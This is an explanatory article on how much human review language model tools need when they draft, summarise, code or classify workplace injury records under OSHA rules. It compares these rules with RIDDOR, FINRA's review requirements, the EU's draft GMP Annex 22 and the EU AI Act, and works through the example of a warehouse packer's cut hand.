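# Human review of language model tools in regulated work: the case of workplace safety incident reports

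## The incident record, the duties attached to it, and where a language model comes in

Human review of a language model tool means that a person checks the tool's output, before or after anyone relies on it. Companies now use such tools to draft, summarise, classify and file documents that the law requires them to keep, and how much checking is needed depends heavily on the document. The workplace injury record is a useful case because its rules are public and exact, its forms are short, and a wrong entry can stay in it for years. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, sets these rules in Part 1904 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government publishes the current text online as the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

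A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further so that the continuation takes the form of an answer or a finished task. The model can then turn a worker's rambling account into a clean paragraph, or the paragraph into a filled-in form. But it generates unsupported statements in the same way as supported ones, and the prose is equally good, so a reader cannot tell them apart by style.

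Prior review means that a person checks and approves an output before anyone uses or files it. This is the strict meaning of "human in the loop", though people also use the phrase for much weaker arrangements, such as a supervisor who could in principle look at the screen. Under after-the-fact review, outputs take effect at once and a person checks some or all of them later. The choice matters most for official records, meaning documents that a law or regulator requires an organisation to keep, submit or certify. Workers and regulators rely on these records, unlike a safety manager's private notes, and may have a copy before the later check.

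Review is hard because of silent errors, which are wrong or missing statements that look normal and trigger no warning. Risk & Insurance's *EHS Professionals Share How They Are Using AI to Make Workplaces Safer* (EHS means environment, health and safety) gives an example from outside record-keeping. A safety professional named Brandon used an AI tool to research overpressure protection for chemical reactors. He wanted data on rupture disks but got data on pressure relief valves, a different device that does a similar job. With decades in the field, he noticed at once, but he worries that less experienced people would not. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed tool, but the type of error is familiar. Omissions are even harder to catch because there is no text for the reviewer to check.

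### A cut hand and the test for a recordable case

A warehouse packer cuts a hand. A clinic closes the wound with staples, and the packer is not allowed to do routine lifting for the next two days. The employer must determine whether this is a recordable case, meaning a work-related injury or illness that OSHA's rules require employers to log.

Under section 1904.1, in eCFR, a company that had ten or fewer employees throughout the previous calendar year does not have to keep a log unless the government tells it otherwise in writing, and neither do establishments in certain industries. If the warehouse is bigger than that, eCFR's *Other OSHA Injury and Illness Recordkeeping Requirements* requires it to record injuries to everyone on its payroll and to anyone else whose work it supervises day to day. Warehouse packers often come from agencies. If the warehouse supervises the packer's daily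 work, the case belongs on the warehouse's log, and the warehouse and the agency should coordinate so that the case appears on only one log.

Section 1904.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets a fixed order for the test. The employer decides first whether the injury is work-related, then whether it is a new case, and then whether its outcome meets the general recording criteria or one of a few special criteria for conditions such as needlestick injuries, tuberculosis and hearing loss.

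Under section 1904.5, an injury is work-related if something in the work environment caused it, contributed to it or significantly aggravated an existing condition. OSHA presumes that any injury that happens in the work environment is work-related, subject to a short list of exceptions. In an example from OSHA's detailed guidance, a maintenance employee is injured while cleaning the company parking lot. The injury is work-related because the employee was there on company business. If an employee crashes a car in the same lot while arriving for work, one of the exceptions applies because the employee was commuting. The packer's cut is clearly work-related because it happened during packing.

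Under section 1904.6, a case is new if the employee has had no earlier recorded injury of the same type to the same part of the body, or had one but recovered completely before a new event at work caused the symptoms to return. This is also easy to decide for a fresh cut, but for a bad back it can be the hardest part of deciding whether to record the case.

The last criterion is the outcome. According to eCFR's *General recording criteria*, a new work-related case is recordable if the worker dies, loses consciousness, has to stay off work for a day or more after the day of the injury, has to do restricted work or another job, or needs medical treatment beyond first aid. A few diagnoses, including cancer, a fractured bone and a punctured eardrum, are recordable even without any of these outcomes.

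OSHA defines "first aid" more narrowly than ordinary usage, as a closed list of fourteen treatments. Anything else that manages or cares for an injury is medical treatment. Observation, counselling and diagnostic procedures such as X-rays are neither. Closing a wound with butterfly bandages or Steri-Strips is first aid, but closing it with stitches or staples is medical treatment. A tetanus shot is first aid and a hepatitis B vaccination is not. OSHA has added in letters to employers that glue used to close a wound is medical treatment, while a liquid bandage is first aid. The same rules apply whoever gives the treatment, so a plaster is first aid even when a surgeon puts it on.

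Work is restricted when the employer keeps the worker from performing one or more "routine functions" of the job or from working a full shift, or when a doctor or other licensed health professional recommends either restriction. A routine function is an activity that the worker performs at least once a week. A recommended restriction counts even if the worker ignores it, but a restriction that covers only the day of the injury does not. If the clinic writes a vague recommendation such as "light duty", the employer may ask for clarification and must record the case as restricted work if it gets no answer.

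The staples and the lifting restriction each make the packer's case recordable, but it gets only one classification on the log. The packer had restricted work but no days away, so the employer ticks the box for job transfer or restriction and enters two days, counting from the day after the injury. The count uses calendar days, so a two-day restriction from the clinic would also have counted if it had fallen on a weekend when the packer was not due to work.

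The two deciding facts come from different places. The staples are in the clinic's paperwork, while the fact that this packer routinely lifts comes from knowledge of the job, which the clinic may not have and its note may not mention. A person or a tool has to combine the two. A log entry that called the treatment a bandage and left out the restriction would describe an injury that did not belong in the log.

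Recording an injury does not mean that the employer or the worker was at fault, or that anyone broke an OSHA rule, according to a note at the start of eCFR's *29 CFR Part 1904*.

### Forms, deadlines and who gets to see them

eCFR's *Forms* describes the three documents that make up the record. Form 301 is the detailed report on a single case, covering what the worker was doing just before the incident, what happened, what the injury was and what object caused it. The OSHA 300 Log is the running list of recordable cases, with a line or two for each. Form 300A is the annual summary. An employer may use equivalent forms, such as an insurer's, if they hold the same information and are as readable, and may keep the records on a computer that can produce the forms when needed. That provision does not prohibit an employer from using software, including a language model, to fill in the forms.

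If the packer's accident happened on Tuesday 3 March 2026, and the employer heard about it the same day, the calendar looks like this.

| Duty | Time limit | The packer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Report a death to OSHA | 8 hours | Does not apply |
| Report an in-patient hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye to OSHA | 24 hours | Does not apply |
| Complete Form 301 and enter the case on the 300 Log | 7 calendar days after learning of a recordable case | 10 March 2026 |
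| Review the log, then certify and post Form 300A | Posted from 1 February to 30 April | From 1 February 2027 |
| Submit data electronically, if the establishment is in a covered group | 2 March of the following year | 2 March 2027 |
| Keep all three documents and update the log | 5 years after the end of the calendar year | 31 December 2031 |

Severe injuries have short reporting deadlines, which also depend on definitions. eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* defines hospitalisation as formal admission for care or treatment, so a night spent only under observation needs no report. Amputation includes the loss of a fingertip, with or without bone, but excludes an avulsion, in which force tears tissue away. If the packer's blade had cut off a fingertip, the employer would have had 24 hours to report it to OSHA. The time allowed starts when the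 employer "or any of your agent(s)" learns of the event. A death must be reported if it occurs within 30 days of the incident, but a hospitalisation, amputation or eye loss only if it occurs within 24 hours. Even employers exempt from keeping a log have to make these reports.

Employers must leave the worker's name off the log in some cases. They write "privacy case" instead and keep a separate confidential list of names. This applies to injuries to intimate body parts, sexual assaults, mental illness, HIV infection, hepatitis, tuberculosis, needlesticks and cuts from objects contaminated with another person's blood, and other illnesses if the worker asks for it. Employers cannot add other kinds of case because they think them embarrassing. A packer's cut from a box knife is ordinarily logged under the packer's name, but it is a privacy case if the knife was contaminated with blood from a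 colleague who cut himself on it a minute earlier. The only evidence of the colleague's cut might be half a sentence in somebody's account.

Not every employer sends its records to OSHA. According to eCFR's *Electronic submission of Employer Identification Number (EIN) and injury and illness records*, establishments with 250 or more employees submit the data from Form 300A if they are required to keep records, and so do those with 20 to 249 employees in listed industries. Establishments with 100 or more employees in a second list of industries also submit the contents of the log and of every Form 301. They leave out the worker's name and address, the name of the treating professional and the details of an outside clinic. These exclusions apply only to particular fields, so a name in the free-text description on Form 301, such as "Maria cut her hand", would still be submitted. Employers who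 use software to write the descriptions therefore have reason to check whether it includes names.

During the five years that the records must be kept, the employer must add newly discovered cases to the log and change an entry if the classification, description or outcome of the case changes. It does not have to update Form 301 or the annual summary. A mistake in the packer's Form 301 can therefore remain until the end of 2031 even if the company fully complies with the retention rule.

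The packer can find the mistake by requesting the records. Current and former employees and their representatives may ask for the log of any establishment where they have worked, and the employer must provide a copy, with names included, by the end of the next business day. The same deadline applies when the packer asks for his or her own Form 301. A union representative can get only the part of the form that describes the case, within seven calendar days. The packer knows better than anyone whether there were staples, so access to the records is a useful check. But it depends on the packer asking, and an injured worker who has no reason to suspect a mistake is unlikely to do so.

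### What the executive certifies

Before posting the summary, the employer must review the whole log, verify that it is complete and accurate, and correct any errors or omissions. Section 1904.32 requires the review to be as extensive as necessary to make the entries complete and correct, but sets no sample size or minimum effort. A company executive must then certify the summary. This must be an owner (if the company is a sole proprietorship or partnership), an officer of the corporation, the highest-ranking official at the establishment, or that official's immediate supervisor. Mondaq's *REMINDER* calls the belief that any employee can complete the form a common misconception and a frequent source of citations.

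The executive certifies that they have examined the log and reasonably believe the summary is correct and complete. That belief must rest on their "knowledge of the process by which the information was recorded". The executive must therefore know how an injury, such as a packer's cut hand, gets into the log: who hears about it, who receives the clinic's paperwork, who decides that it is recordable and who checks. They need not know the details of each injury, and could hardly be expected to in a company with two hundred cases a year.

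Section 1904.32 does not define a reasonable belief, and its wording fits a clerk better than a language model. An executive who relies on a clerk has a fair idea of what clerks get wrong, and can ask this one why there is no entry for the accident in March. An executive who relies on a model does not automatically have either advantage. On a fair reading, the executive should know at least which fields the model fills, what text it works from, who compares the result with that text, and how often the comparison has turned up a mistake. Knowing only that the company bought a well-regarded compliance product seems a weak basis for a belief about two hundred injuries.

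A less strict reading is possible. Executives have for years certified logs kept in commercial software without inspecting the code, and it would be odd to call all of those certifications unreasonable. It would also be odd to demand that they understand the inside of a neural network, which its developers understand only in part. But ordinary record-keeping software stores what a person typed and adds up the columns, so an executive who knew the people knew most of the process. A model that writes the description or proposes the classification takes over part of what those people did. The vendor can also replace the model with a newer one without the company doing anything. An executive who signs in January 2027 is certifying entries from all of 2026, perhaps from three different models, and testing the first would provide little evidence about the third.

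On the text alone, the more demanding reading is better, because the clause requires the belief to be based on knowledge of the process and makes no exception for parts that are hard to know.

### Penalties, falsification and the missing AI rule

The printed Form 300A carries a warning that knowingly falsifying it may result in a fine. Under section 17(g) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, anyone who knowingly makes a false statement or certification in a record that the Act requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to six months in prison, or both. The word "knowingly" excludes honest mistakes, including those that began with a model. An executive who signed the form after staff had reported that the tool was losing cases would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake.

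Civil penalties are the more common risk. OSHA's current maximum is $16,550 for a serious, other-than-serious or posting violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one. These are still the 2025 figures. *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026) explains that the law ties the yearly increase to the October consumer price index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce for 2025 because of the government shutdown. The maximum is a poor guide to the penalty for one wrong line in a log, because record-keeping violations are ordinarily classed as other-than-serious, where the minimum is zero. For a repeated other-than-serious violation that would otherwise carry no initial penalty, Gilmore gives $472 for the first repeat, $1,182 for the second and $2,364 for the third. However, an area director who wants a deterrent may propose $16,550 for an other-than-serious violation.

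Fines on this scale will not persuade many companies to pay for careful review. A better reason for it is that people use the log to find hazards. A safety manager who sees no hand injuries recorded on the packing line has no reason to check the knives there. Review also matters because software repeats a mistake that a tired clerk might make once. A tool that treats staples as a kind of bandage may misclassify every stapled wound in every warehouse the company owns.

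OSHA has issued no regulations on the use of AI in safety programmes, according to National Law Review's *Implementing AI as a Safety Program Ally in Manufacturing Settings*, which also states that an employer cannot hand its duties to "a vendor or an algorithm". The article is mostly about cameras and sensors on factory floors, but the point also applies to injury records, because Part 1904 places its duties on the employer throughout. A new rule on AI does not seem close. OSHA published its regulatory agenda on 3 July 2026, and J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) highlights items on subjects such as subpoenas, emergency response, heat and respiratory protection. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* counts 30 OSHA proposals and places them in a strongly deregulatory programme, under which federal agencies are to remove ten regulations for each one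 they add.

States that run their own OSHA-approved programmes must follow the federal rules on which injuries are recordable and how employers record them. They may set stricter rules on other matters, such as retention or workers' access, so a company with sites in several states cannot assume that the same settings will work at every site.

### The same cut in Britain

In Great Britain, by contrast, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR) require employers to report individual events to the authorities, and there is no annual summary for an executive to certify. Employers must report deaths, specified injuries such as amputations and most fractures, certain occupational diseases, and dangerous occurrences, which are near misses of listed kinds. Within 15 days of the accident, they must also report any injury that keeps a worker from normal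 work for more than seven days in a row. They must record any injury that does so for more than three days and keep the record for at least three years.

Under British law, whether a cut like the packer's must be recorded or reported depends on how long the worker could not do the job, not on whether it needed staples. Two days without lifting is too short for either a report or a RIDDOR record. The same accident, correctly handled, therefore produces an entry in a five-year official record in Ohio and nothing under RIDDOR in Leeds. A language model has usually been trained on both sets of rules and many loose summaries of each, and the right answer to "is this injury reportable?" depends on the country, which the question does not specify.

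### Where models enter

Many safety departments have taken up AI, but few use it extensively. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safety Is Adopting AI Faster Than You Might Think* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 1,000 safety professionals by the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP). Of those surveyed, 86 percent work for organisations that are at least exploring AI for safety work, and 5 percent say that it is fully integrated. The uses they name include writing reports and analysing incidents. Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety* describes a survey of nearly 1,100 safety leaders by the National Safety Council and Wolters Kluwer Enablon, which sells safety software. About 20 percent said that they use AI extensively, and 62 percent said that they use it moderately or in a limited way. "AI" in such surveys includes cameras and injury prediction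 as well as language models, so neither survey measures the share of injury records that involved a language model. However, ASSP says in a summary of its own white paper that several of its members already use cheap, widely available tools to analyse incident data and speed up safety reporting. In practice, that can mean one person pasting an accident report into a general chatbot, with no vendor or set-up.

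A model can be involved in the packer's case from the first account, if the packer answers a chatbot's questions on a phone or at a kiosk instead of filling in a paper form. The chatbot is available at three in the morning and can follow up on a vague answer. But under section 1904.35 the employer's reporting procedure must not deter or discourage a reasonable employee from reporting an injury accurately, and a chatbot that handles the packer's first language badly might do that. An employer that tells its workers to report to a chatbot would also be wise to assume that the 8 or 24 hours allowed for reporting a severe injury begin when the worker sends the message, even if no manager opens it until after the weekend.

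If the packer speaks instead of typing, a speech recognition model turns the speech into text. Products often combine this model with the language model, which then works from the transcript as if it were what the packer said. If the speech recognition model transcribes "no lifting till Friday" incorrectly, the error passes into everything based on the transcript.

The next task is to summarize the records. The employer may now have the packer's account, a supervisor's email and two pages from the clinic, and it needs a paragraph for Form 301 and a line for the log. Language models are best known for summarizing, and it is probably where they save the most typing. But a summary has to leave details out. The model must keep "staples" and "no lifting for two days" and may drop the X-ray, the tetanus shot and the weather, yet the clinic's pages don't mark which details decide the case under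 section 1904.7.

Coding means assigning categories to a case. The log requires a few, such as injury or type of illness, and many companies and insurers add codes for the body part, the kind of injury and its cause so that they can count similar cases. For the packer, these might be hand, laceration and knife. A case with the wrong code stays in the log, but anyone looking for patterns will count it in the wrong category.

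When a model advises on recordability, it moves from describing the accident to applying the law. A supervisor types in what happened and asks whether it is recordable, or a tool displays a suggested yes or no beside the draft. The model's knowledge of the rule, which is public and much discussed, is a smaller concern than its lack of facts that aren't in the text. For example, no reader could tell only from a clinic note that forbids lifting whether this packer lifts things every week. A careful colleague would ask, and a model may too, but it may instead answer confidently based on an unstated assumption.

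The last step is to fill in the form by entering the name and date, ticking the box for restricted work, and writing "2" in the day count. Some of this doesn't need a language model, since ordinary software can copy a date from one field to another. With full automation, a tool could also send the year's data through the Injury Tracking Application, OSHA's online portal, without anyone looking at it first.

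Some compliance teams already work in roughly that way. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Links Unverified AI Guidance to Higher Regulatory Fines* (2026) reports on a survey of compliance leaders by Enhesa, a regulatory intelligence company. Forty percent said their teams always or often act on AI-generated guidance without expert review, mostly for speed. Thirty percent reported incorrect filings over the past 12 months from wrong or unverified AI output. Among the 37 percent that let AI run fully autonomously on at least one task, 71 percent reported some bad outcome, compared with 47 percent of the rest. Enhesa benefits commercially when companies want expert-checked guidance, the answers are self-reported, and the questions covered regulatory compliance in general, with injury logs at most a small part of it. Teams that automate more may simply have more filings to get wrong. The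 survey is decent evidence that unreviewed use is common, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the missing review causes. Its results also don't distinguish a tool that rewords a paragraph from one that decides whether the packer's injury goes into the log.

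## Deciding which tasks need a person before the output is used

The same product often both rewords paragraphs and decides whether an injury is recordable, and these tasks need different checks. A department therefore has to ask whether each output needs human review, since a single answer for the whole product would not be useful. Most of this work is clerical. The department lists the outputs, finds out where they go, and asks the same five questions about each one.

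### Listing the outputs and finding where they end up

Someone in the department first lists every kind of text, code, score or answer that staff get from a language model, including output from chatbots the company never bought. One product usually needs several entries. If an incident tool summarises the packer's account, codes the injury and displays a suggested answer on whether the injury is recordable, it has three outputs, and each may need a different check.

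The list will probably be longer than the safety manager expects. In the National Safety Council and Wolters Kluwer Enablon survey of 1,053 US safety leaders and professionals, 82 percent already used AI to some degree, 16 percent were exploring or piloting it, and only 2 percent reported no current use or plans (Occupational Health & Safety, *AI in Workplace Safety Moves Beyond Experimentation*, 2026).

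ASSP's survey found less use than this one, perhaps partly because "extensive" use is easier to claim than "fully integrated" use. EHS Today's *AI Adoption Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026) adds that 66 percent of the companies that ASSP found exploring or using AI began within the past two years. Most of them cannot have kept an AI-assisted injury record for the five years that OSHA requires, and they have had little time to learn which outputs are likely to be wrong. A department cannot tell from these adoption figures how much checking its peers do.

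The next step is to trace each output to the last place it is used. The person who runs the tool often knows only the first recipient. For example, she might send a weekly digest of incidents to the site managers, one of whom forwards it to a clerk, who copies two sentences into a Form 301. An easy way to find these later uses is to take five recent outputs of each kind, pick a distinctive phrase from each, and search for it in the company's mail, shared folders and injury records.

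### Five questions for each output

1. Who relies on the output, and do they have the original in front of them? A safety manager who asks for a summary and then reads the report can correct the summary. A supervisor who receives only the summary cannot.
2. Does a legal duty attach to it? Forms, deadlines and certifications all count, including those that the output reaches only after someone copies it.
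3. Would an error show? If a search for knife injuries returns a forklift accident, the user can see the mistake. A translation that drops the word "not" looks fine to anyone who cannot read the language.
4. Can the department undo it before it does harm? Recoding a closed case takes a minute. Nobody can undo a missed reporting deadline, or a shift spent cleaning a machine that the crew wrongly believed to be off.
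5. How many outputs are there? A department can read two hundred injury descriptions a year with care, but probably not six thousand near-miss reports.

The department has four options for each task. With "no individual review", only the person using the output checks it. In a "sample audit", a person checks a random share of the outputs after they are used. With prior review, a person checks every output before it is used. The strictest option is not to leave the task to the model, although the model may still help with parts of it.

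Each task should be checked against the strictest option first, then the less strict ones in order. The task should not be left to the model if the output would settle a question that the law assigns to the employer, or one that ordinary software can answer exactly. A person should review the output before it is used if it goes into an official record, or if the user would not notice an error and someone could act on it before a later check found it. If the user would not notice errors but they would be easy to reverse, auditing a sample is enough. If errors would be obvious to the user, the output does not need individual review.

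The number of outputs comes last because it affects how a department can check them but has little effect on how much one error matters. Sampling also serves a different purpose from review before use. It can show that a tool has started to confuse hands with wrists, but an audit of 5 percent of outputs leaves, on average, about 95 percent of the errors uncorrected, so it gives almost no protection to a worker whose record is wrong. A confidence threshold, the score below which a tool sends an output to a person, cannot replace the five questions because the score does not measure how serious a mistake would be.

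### Twelve tasks in a safety department

The answers below suit a US employer with a few hundred injuries and several thousand near-miss reports a year. A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but did not. A toolbox talk is a short safety briefing that a supervisor gives before a shift.

| Task | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching old incident reports | No individual review | The user opens the reports and sees at once if they are irrelevant |
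| Tidying the grammar of a manager's own memo | No individual review | The manager knows what the memo should say and reads it before sending it |
| Grouping near misses by theme | Sample audit | There are thousands, and staff can regroup them later, but a report in the wrong group does not stand out |
| Coding closed cases by body part and cause | Sample audit | The codes feed internal counts, and staff can correct them in bulk |
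| Translating a toolbox talk | Prior review | Workers act on it the same morning, and the supervisor may be unable to read it |
| Writing the monthly trend analysis | Prior review | Managers use it to choose which hazards to fix, and cannot see a hazard that it leaves out |
| Summarising a case for the file | Prior review | Staff copy summaries into Form 301 |
| Transcribing a worker's spoken account | Prior review, by the worker if possible | Every later document depends on it |
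| Drafting the description on Form 301 | Prior review | It is part of an official record, and a mistake can stay there for five years |
| Deciding that a new report is not urgent | Not to be left to the model | Nobody can recover a missed 8-hour or 24-hour deadline |
| Deciding whether a case is recordable | Not to be left to the model | The answer depends on facts outside the text, and the employer must be able to explain it |
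| Adding up the totals for Form 300A | Not to be left to the model | Ordinary software adds exactly and costs nothing extra |

Several of these answers depend on what the output is for. A search needs no separate check if the user wants to find something that exists. But suppose a supervisor searches for an earlier back injury to decide whether today's counts as a new case. An empty result is then dangerous, because the model may have missed a report that mentions only a "lumbar strain", and nothing on the screen would show that. In this case, a person should read through the worker's earlier entries in the log.

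The translation needs a reviewer who reads both languages. A common shortcut is to have the model translate the text back into English and compare the two English versions. This catches some mistakes, but the model may smooth over clumsy or ambiguous phrases as it translates back, making the English read better than what the crew will hear. If no bilingual reviewer is available before the shift, it is safer to reuse an older talk that someone has already checked.

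Missing an urgent report is much worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm leads a manager to make an unnecessary phone call, but if the model files an amputated fingertip under "minor cuts", the 24-hour deadline may pass before anyone opens the message. A department can sensibly let the model move reports to the top of the queue, but a person still has to read the ones at the bottom on the same day.

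The most debatable line in the table is the one that says a model should not decide recordability. A current model may well apply OSHA's first-aid list more consistently than a supervisor at the end of a double shift, but it still lacks facts that are not in the documents, such as the packer's weekly lifting. It is better to have the model pick out candidate facts from the documents, such as the staples and the two days without lifting, and have a person confirm them and add what is missing. A rules engine, which is ordinary software that applies fixed legal criteria and gives the same answer each time for the same facts, then determines whether the injury is recordable. The employer can later show an inspector which fact led to which answer.

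The model's output can still serve as a second opinion. If the person sees it only after deciding, they have not started from the model's answer, and a disagreement is a reason to look again.

### Why "internal" is a poor test

Some internal outputs need a person's review before use, and some external or official ones do not, so a rule that requires review only for external and official outputs would missort some tasks. The rule is still right in many cases, because outsiders cannot ask the author what a sentence meant, official records last for years, and at least one company has had to compensate a customer for a chatbot's wrong answer.

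Text written for internal use can end up in an official record. Suppose a model summarises the packer's accident for the shift handover as "cut to hand, wound closed at clinic, back at work next day". The summary is accurate and tells the incoming supervisor enough. Six days later, a clerk who has to finish Form 301 finds it in the case file and pastes it in. The form now omits the staples and the lifting restriction, which are the reason for recording the case. Nobody made an obvious mistake, and a reviewer who checked the handover note for accuracy would have passed it.

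The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, deals with the same problem by setting different levels of review for different audiences. Its rule *2210. Communications with the Public* treats messages that go only to institutional investors, such as other brokerage firms, more lightly than messages to retail investors, and excludes a firm's internal communications from the institutional category. But a firm may not treat a message as institutional if it has reason to believe that someone will forward all or part of it to a retail investor. FINRA also interprets "internal" narrowly. According to its published answers to firms, training material is no longer internal once a firm uses it to train another firm's representatives, even if the two firms are affiliated. A warehouse that shares incident summaries with the agency that employs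 its packers is in a similar position.

An internal document can also cause harm. For example, three workers might report near misses on the same conveyor. One writes that a glove got caught, another that the belt pulled at a sleeve, and a third that "the roller nearly had my cuff". If a model files these reports under protective equipment, clothing and machinery, none of the groups is large enough to appear in the monthly trend analysis, and nobody looks at the conveyor's missing guard. No law requires the analysis, and its error doesn't reach a regulator until a worker loses a finger. For this reason, the table lists prior review for the analysis but only a sample audit for the grouping. The reviewer should read some raw reports as well as the finished analysis, because they can't tell from the analysis alone what is missing.

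Some external text needs very little checking. FINRA does not require prior approval of a message to retail investors if it makes no recommendation and promotes no product or service, provided the firm supervises it like ordinary correspondence. Firms also do not have to refile a template if they have only updated its statistics. The equivalent in a safety department is a notice telling visitors where to collect a hard hat. A person should approve the template once, and software can then change the date every week.

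### The cost of reviewing everything

Reviewers have a fixed amount of time, so putting every output through prior review leaves less time for each one. Suppose one reviewer has twenty hours a month and the department produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 go into official records. If she reviews everything, she has 72 seconds for each output, which is enough to tell whether a paragraph reads well but not to find silent errors in a paragraph that does. If she reviews only the 100, she has twelve minutes for each, which is long enough to open the clinic's paperwork and compare it with the draft.

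Reviewing everything also makes approvals harder to interpret. If the same signature appears on a reworded memo and on a Form 301, an executive who must certify the annual summary cannot tell which signatures mean that the reviewer checked the document against its sources.

In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on 9 July, FINRA proposes to let each firm decide which categories of retail communication need approval before use. At present, a registered principal, a supervisor with the right qualification, must approve each one before the firm uses it. A communication counts as retail if it reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. FINRA's reasons include the speed and volume of AI-generated communications, and commenters' view that the existing requirement fits badly with the use of AI to review communications. The comment period ran until 11 September 2026, and firms must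 follow the existing rule until an amendment takes effect.

Under the proposal, a firm that stopped reviewing everything in advance would have to train its staff in the new procedures, document the training, monitor whether people followed the procedures, and keep evidence of all this for FINRA. It would also have to weigh factors including the complexity of the product, the experience of whoever prepared the text, whether the text contains a recommendation, and how the firm distributes it. Several of these resemble the five questions above. The list also includes the firm's history of problems with a particular product, service or method, which a safety department should add to the five questions. If a sample audit keeps finding the same error in the coding of closed cases, that task should be under prior review until somebody has fixed the cause.

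FINRA's figures are a rare measure of how many noncompliant communications qualified reviewers approve. A qualified principal must approve any communication before the firm files it, and FINRA's staff then review it again. Of the 172,898 retail communications that firms filed after first use between 2023 and 2025, the staff found 10 percent noncompliant. Of the 4,501 that firms filed before use, they found 24 percent noncompliant. Principals had supposedly approved these noncompliant communications, which numbered more than 17,000. The figures do not give a catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds, because nobody counted the errors that principals caught and corrected. They also cover financial marketing of all kinds, most of which may have involved no AI.

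The higher noncompliance rate for communications filed before use comes largely from new firms, so it is not evidence that filing in advance makes things worse. New firms have to file many of their communications in advance during their first year, and 889 of their 1,295 filings, about 69 percent, were noncompliant. Without them, the rate for filings before use drops to roughly 6 percent. This also weakens one of FINRA's arguments for letting firms publish certain fund rankings and comparisons before filing them. FINRA calls the risk small partly because only 13 percent of those filings were noncompliant, compared with 24 percent of all filings before use. But new firms raise the 24 percent figure, and 13 percent is higher than the rate for communications that firms already file after use.

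The result for new firms suggests a precaution for injury records. Inexperience seems to have predicted trouble much better than the type of document did, and when a department installs a new tool, or an old tool gets a new model, nobody there yet knows what errors it tends to make. The department could reasonably put all the tool's outputs through prior review for the first few months, including those that the table assigns to a sample audit, and relax the check only once it has counted the errors. The comparison is loose, since new brokerage firms were getting used to FINRA's rules and a model's mistakes have other causes, but the precaution takes little extra work.

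### A stricter line in medicines manufacturing

European rules for making medicines may set limits by type of technology. The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) is due to gain an Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The draft, also published by PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Language models often do not, and under the draft they "should not be used in critical GMP applications", so a human check would not make those uses acceptable. Manufacturers could still use them for work with no direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, provided that qualified and trained staff are responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable.

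That position may not last. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing the exclusion and arranged a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026. GMP Publishing reports elsewhere that many respondents to the consultation wanted the agency to regulate applications by their importance and intended use, with suitable controls, instead of prohibiting a technology. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI services to drug makers, still described the text as a consultation draft after an update on 19 October.

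The draft calls for identical outputs with good reason. If two packers have the same surgical staples and the same work restriction, their cases should get the same answer, and a rules engine guarantees this once a person has confirmed the facts. But a ban based on the type of technology would be too blunt for injury records. Applied to Form 301, it could forbid a model from drafting a description that a person then compares line by line with the clinic's note, while permitting a deterministic program that was consistently wrong about staples.

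### When an incident tool is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that put a system in this class, and several concern employment. These include making decisions about the terms of work, promotion or dismissal; allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits; and monitoring or evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

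A tool that an employer uses only to write up injuries and keep legally required records probably does not belong in the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems from the monitoring and evaluation category if employers use them exclusively to meet external legal obligations or purely for medical or safety reasons. The exclusion for legal obligations applies only as long as nobody also uses the system to evaluate workers.

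An employer could break that condition without noticing. The Commission counts adherence to workplace rules as behaviour, including potential adherence, and gives "employee risk profiling" as an example. The vendor of an incident tool might add a page that ranks workers by their past accidents and predicts who will have the next one. The safety manager may see this as accident prevention. But if a supervisor uses the ranking to decide who gets overtime, the tool is being used to evaluate workers for employment purposes, which breaks the condition even though the tool also fills in injury forms.

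Article 6(3) of the Act gives some systems with an Annex III use a way out. A provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can exempt a system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
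- it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Its examples of exempt systems include one that compiles attendance records into monthly reports without scoring anyone, and a writing assistant that polishes promotion reports after managers have decided whom to promote. Sorting incident reports by site would probably qualify. Advising that a particular packer get a formal warning would not count as preparatory, because a specific recommendation in an individual case plays a decisive role in the decision. A provider also cannot qualify by splitting a tool into modules that look harmless separately if together they materially influence such decisions. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as their reliability or behaviour, is never exempt, which almost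 certainly rules out the accident ranking.

Whether a tool is high-risk depends on what it is for, so adding a reviewer does not remove it from that class. Human involvement affects the classification only as evidence that the tool's own task is narrow or preparatory. Article 14 requires human oversight of systems already classed as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking), and override or disregard its output. Having a person sign off on every output might help a company meet Article 14, but it does not show that the tool is exempt.

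General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because their sellers advertise them for almost anything. In the general part of its draft, the European Commission considers the provider's instructions, terms and sales material together. If these present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. An employer that turns a chatbot that is not high-risk into a tool for ranking workers may take on the duties of a provider.

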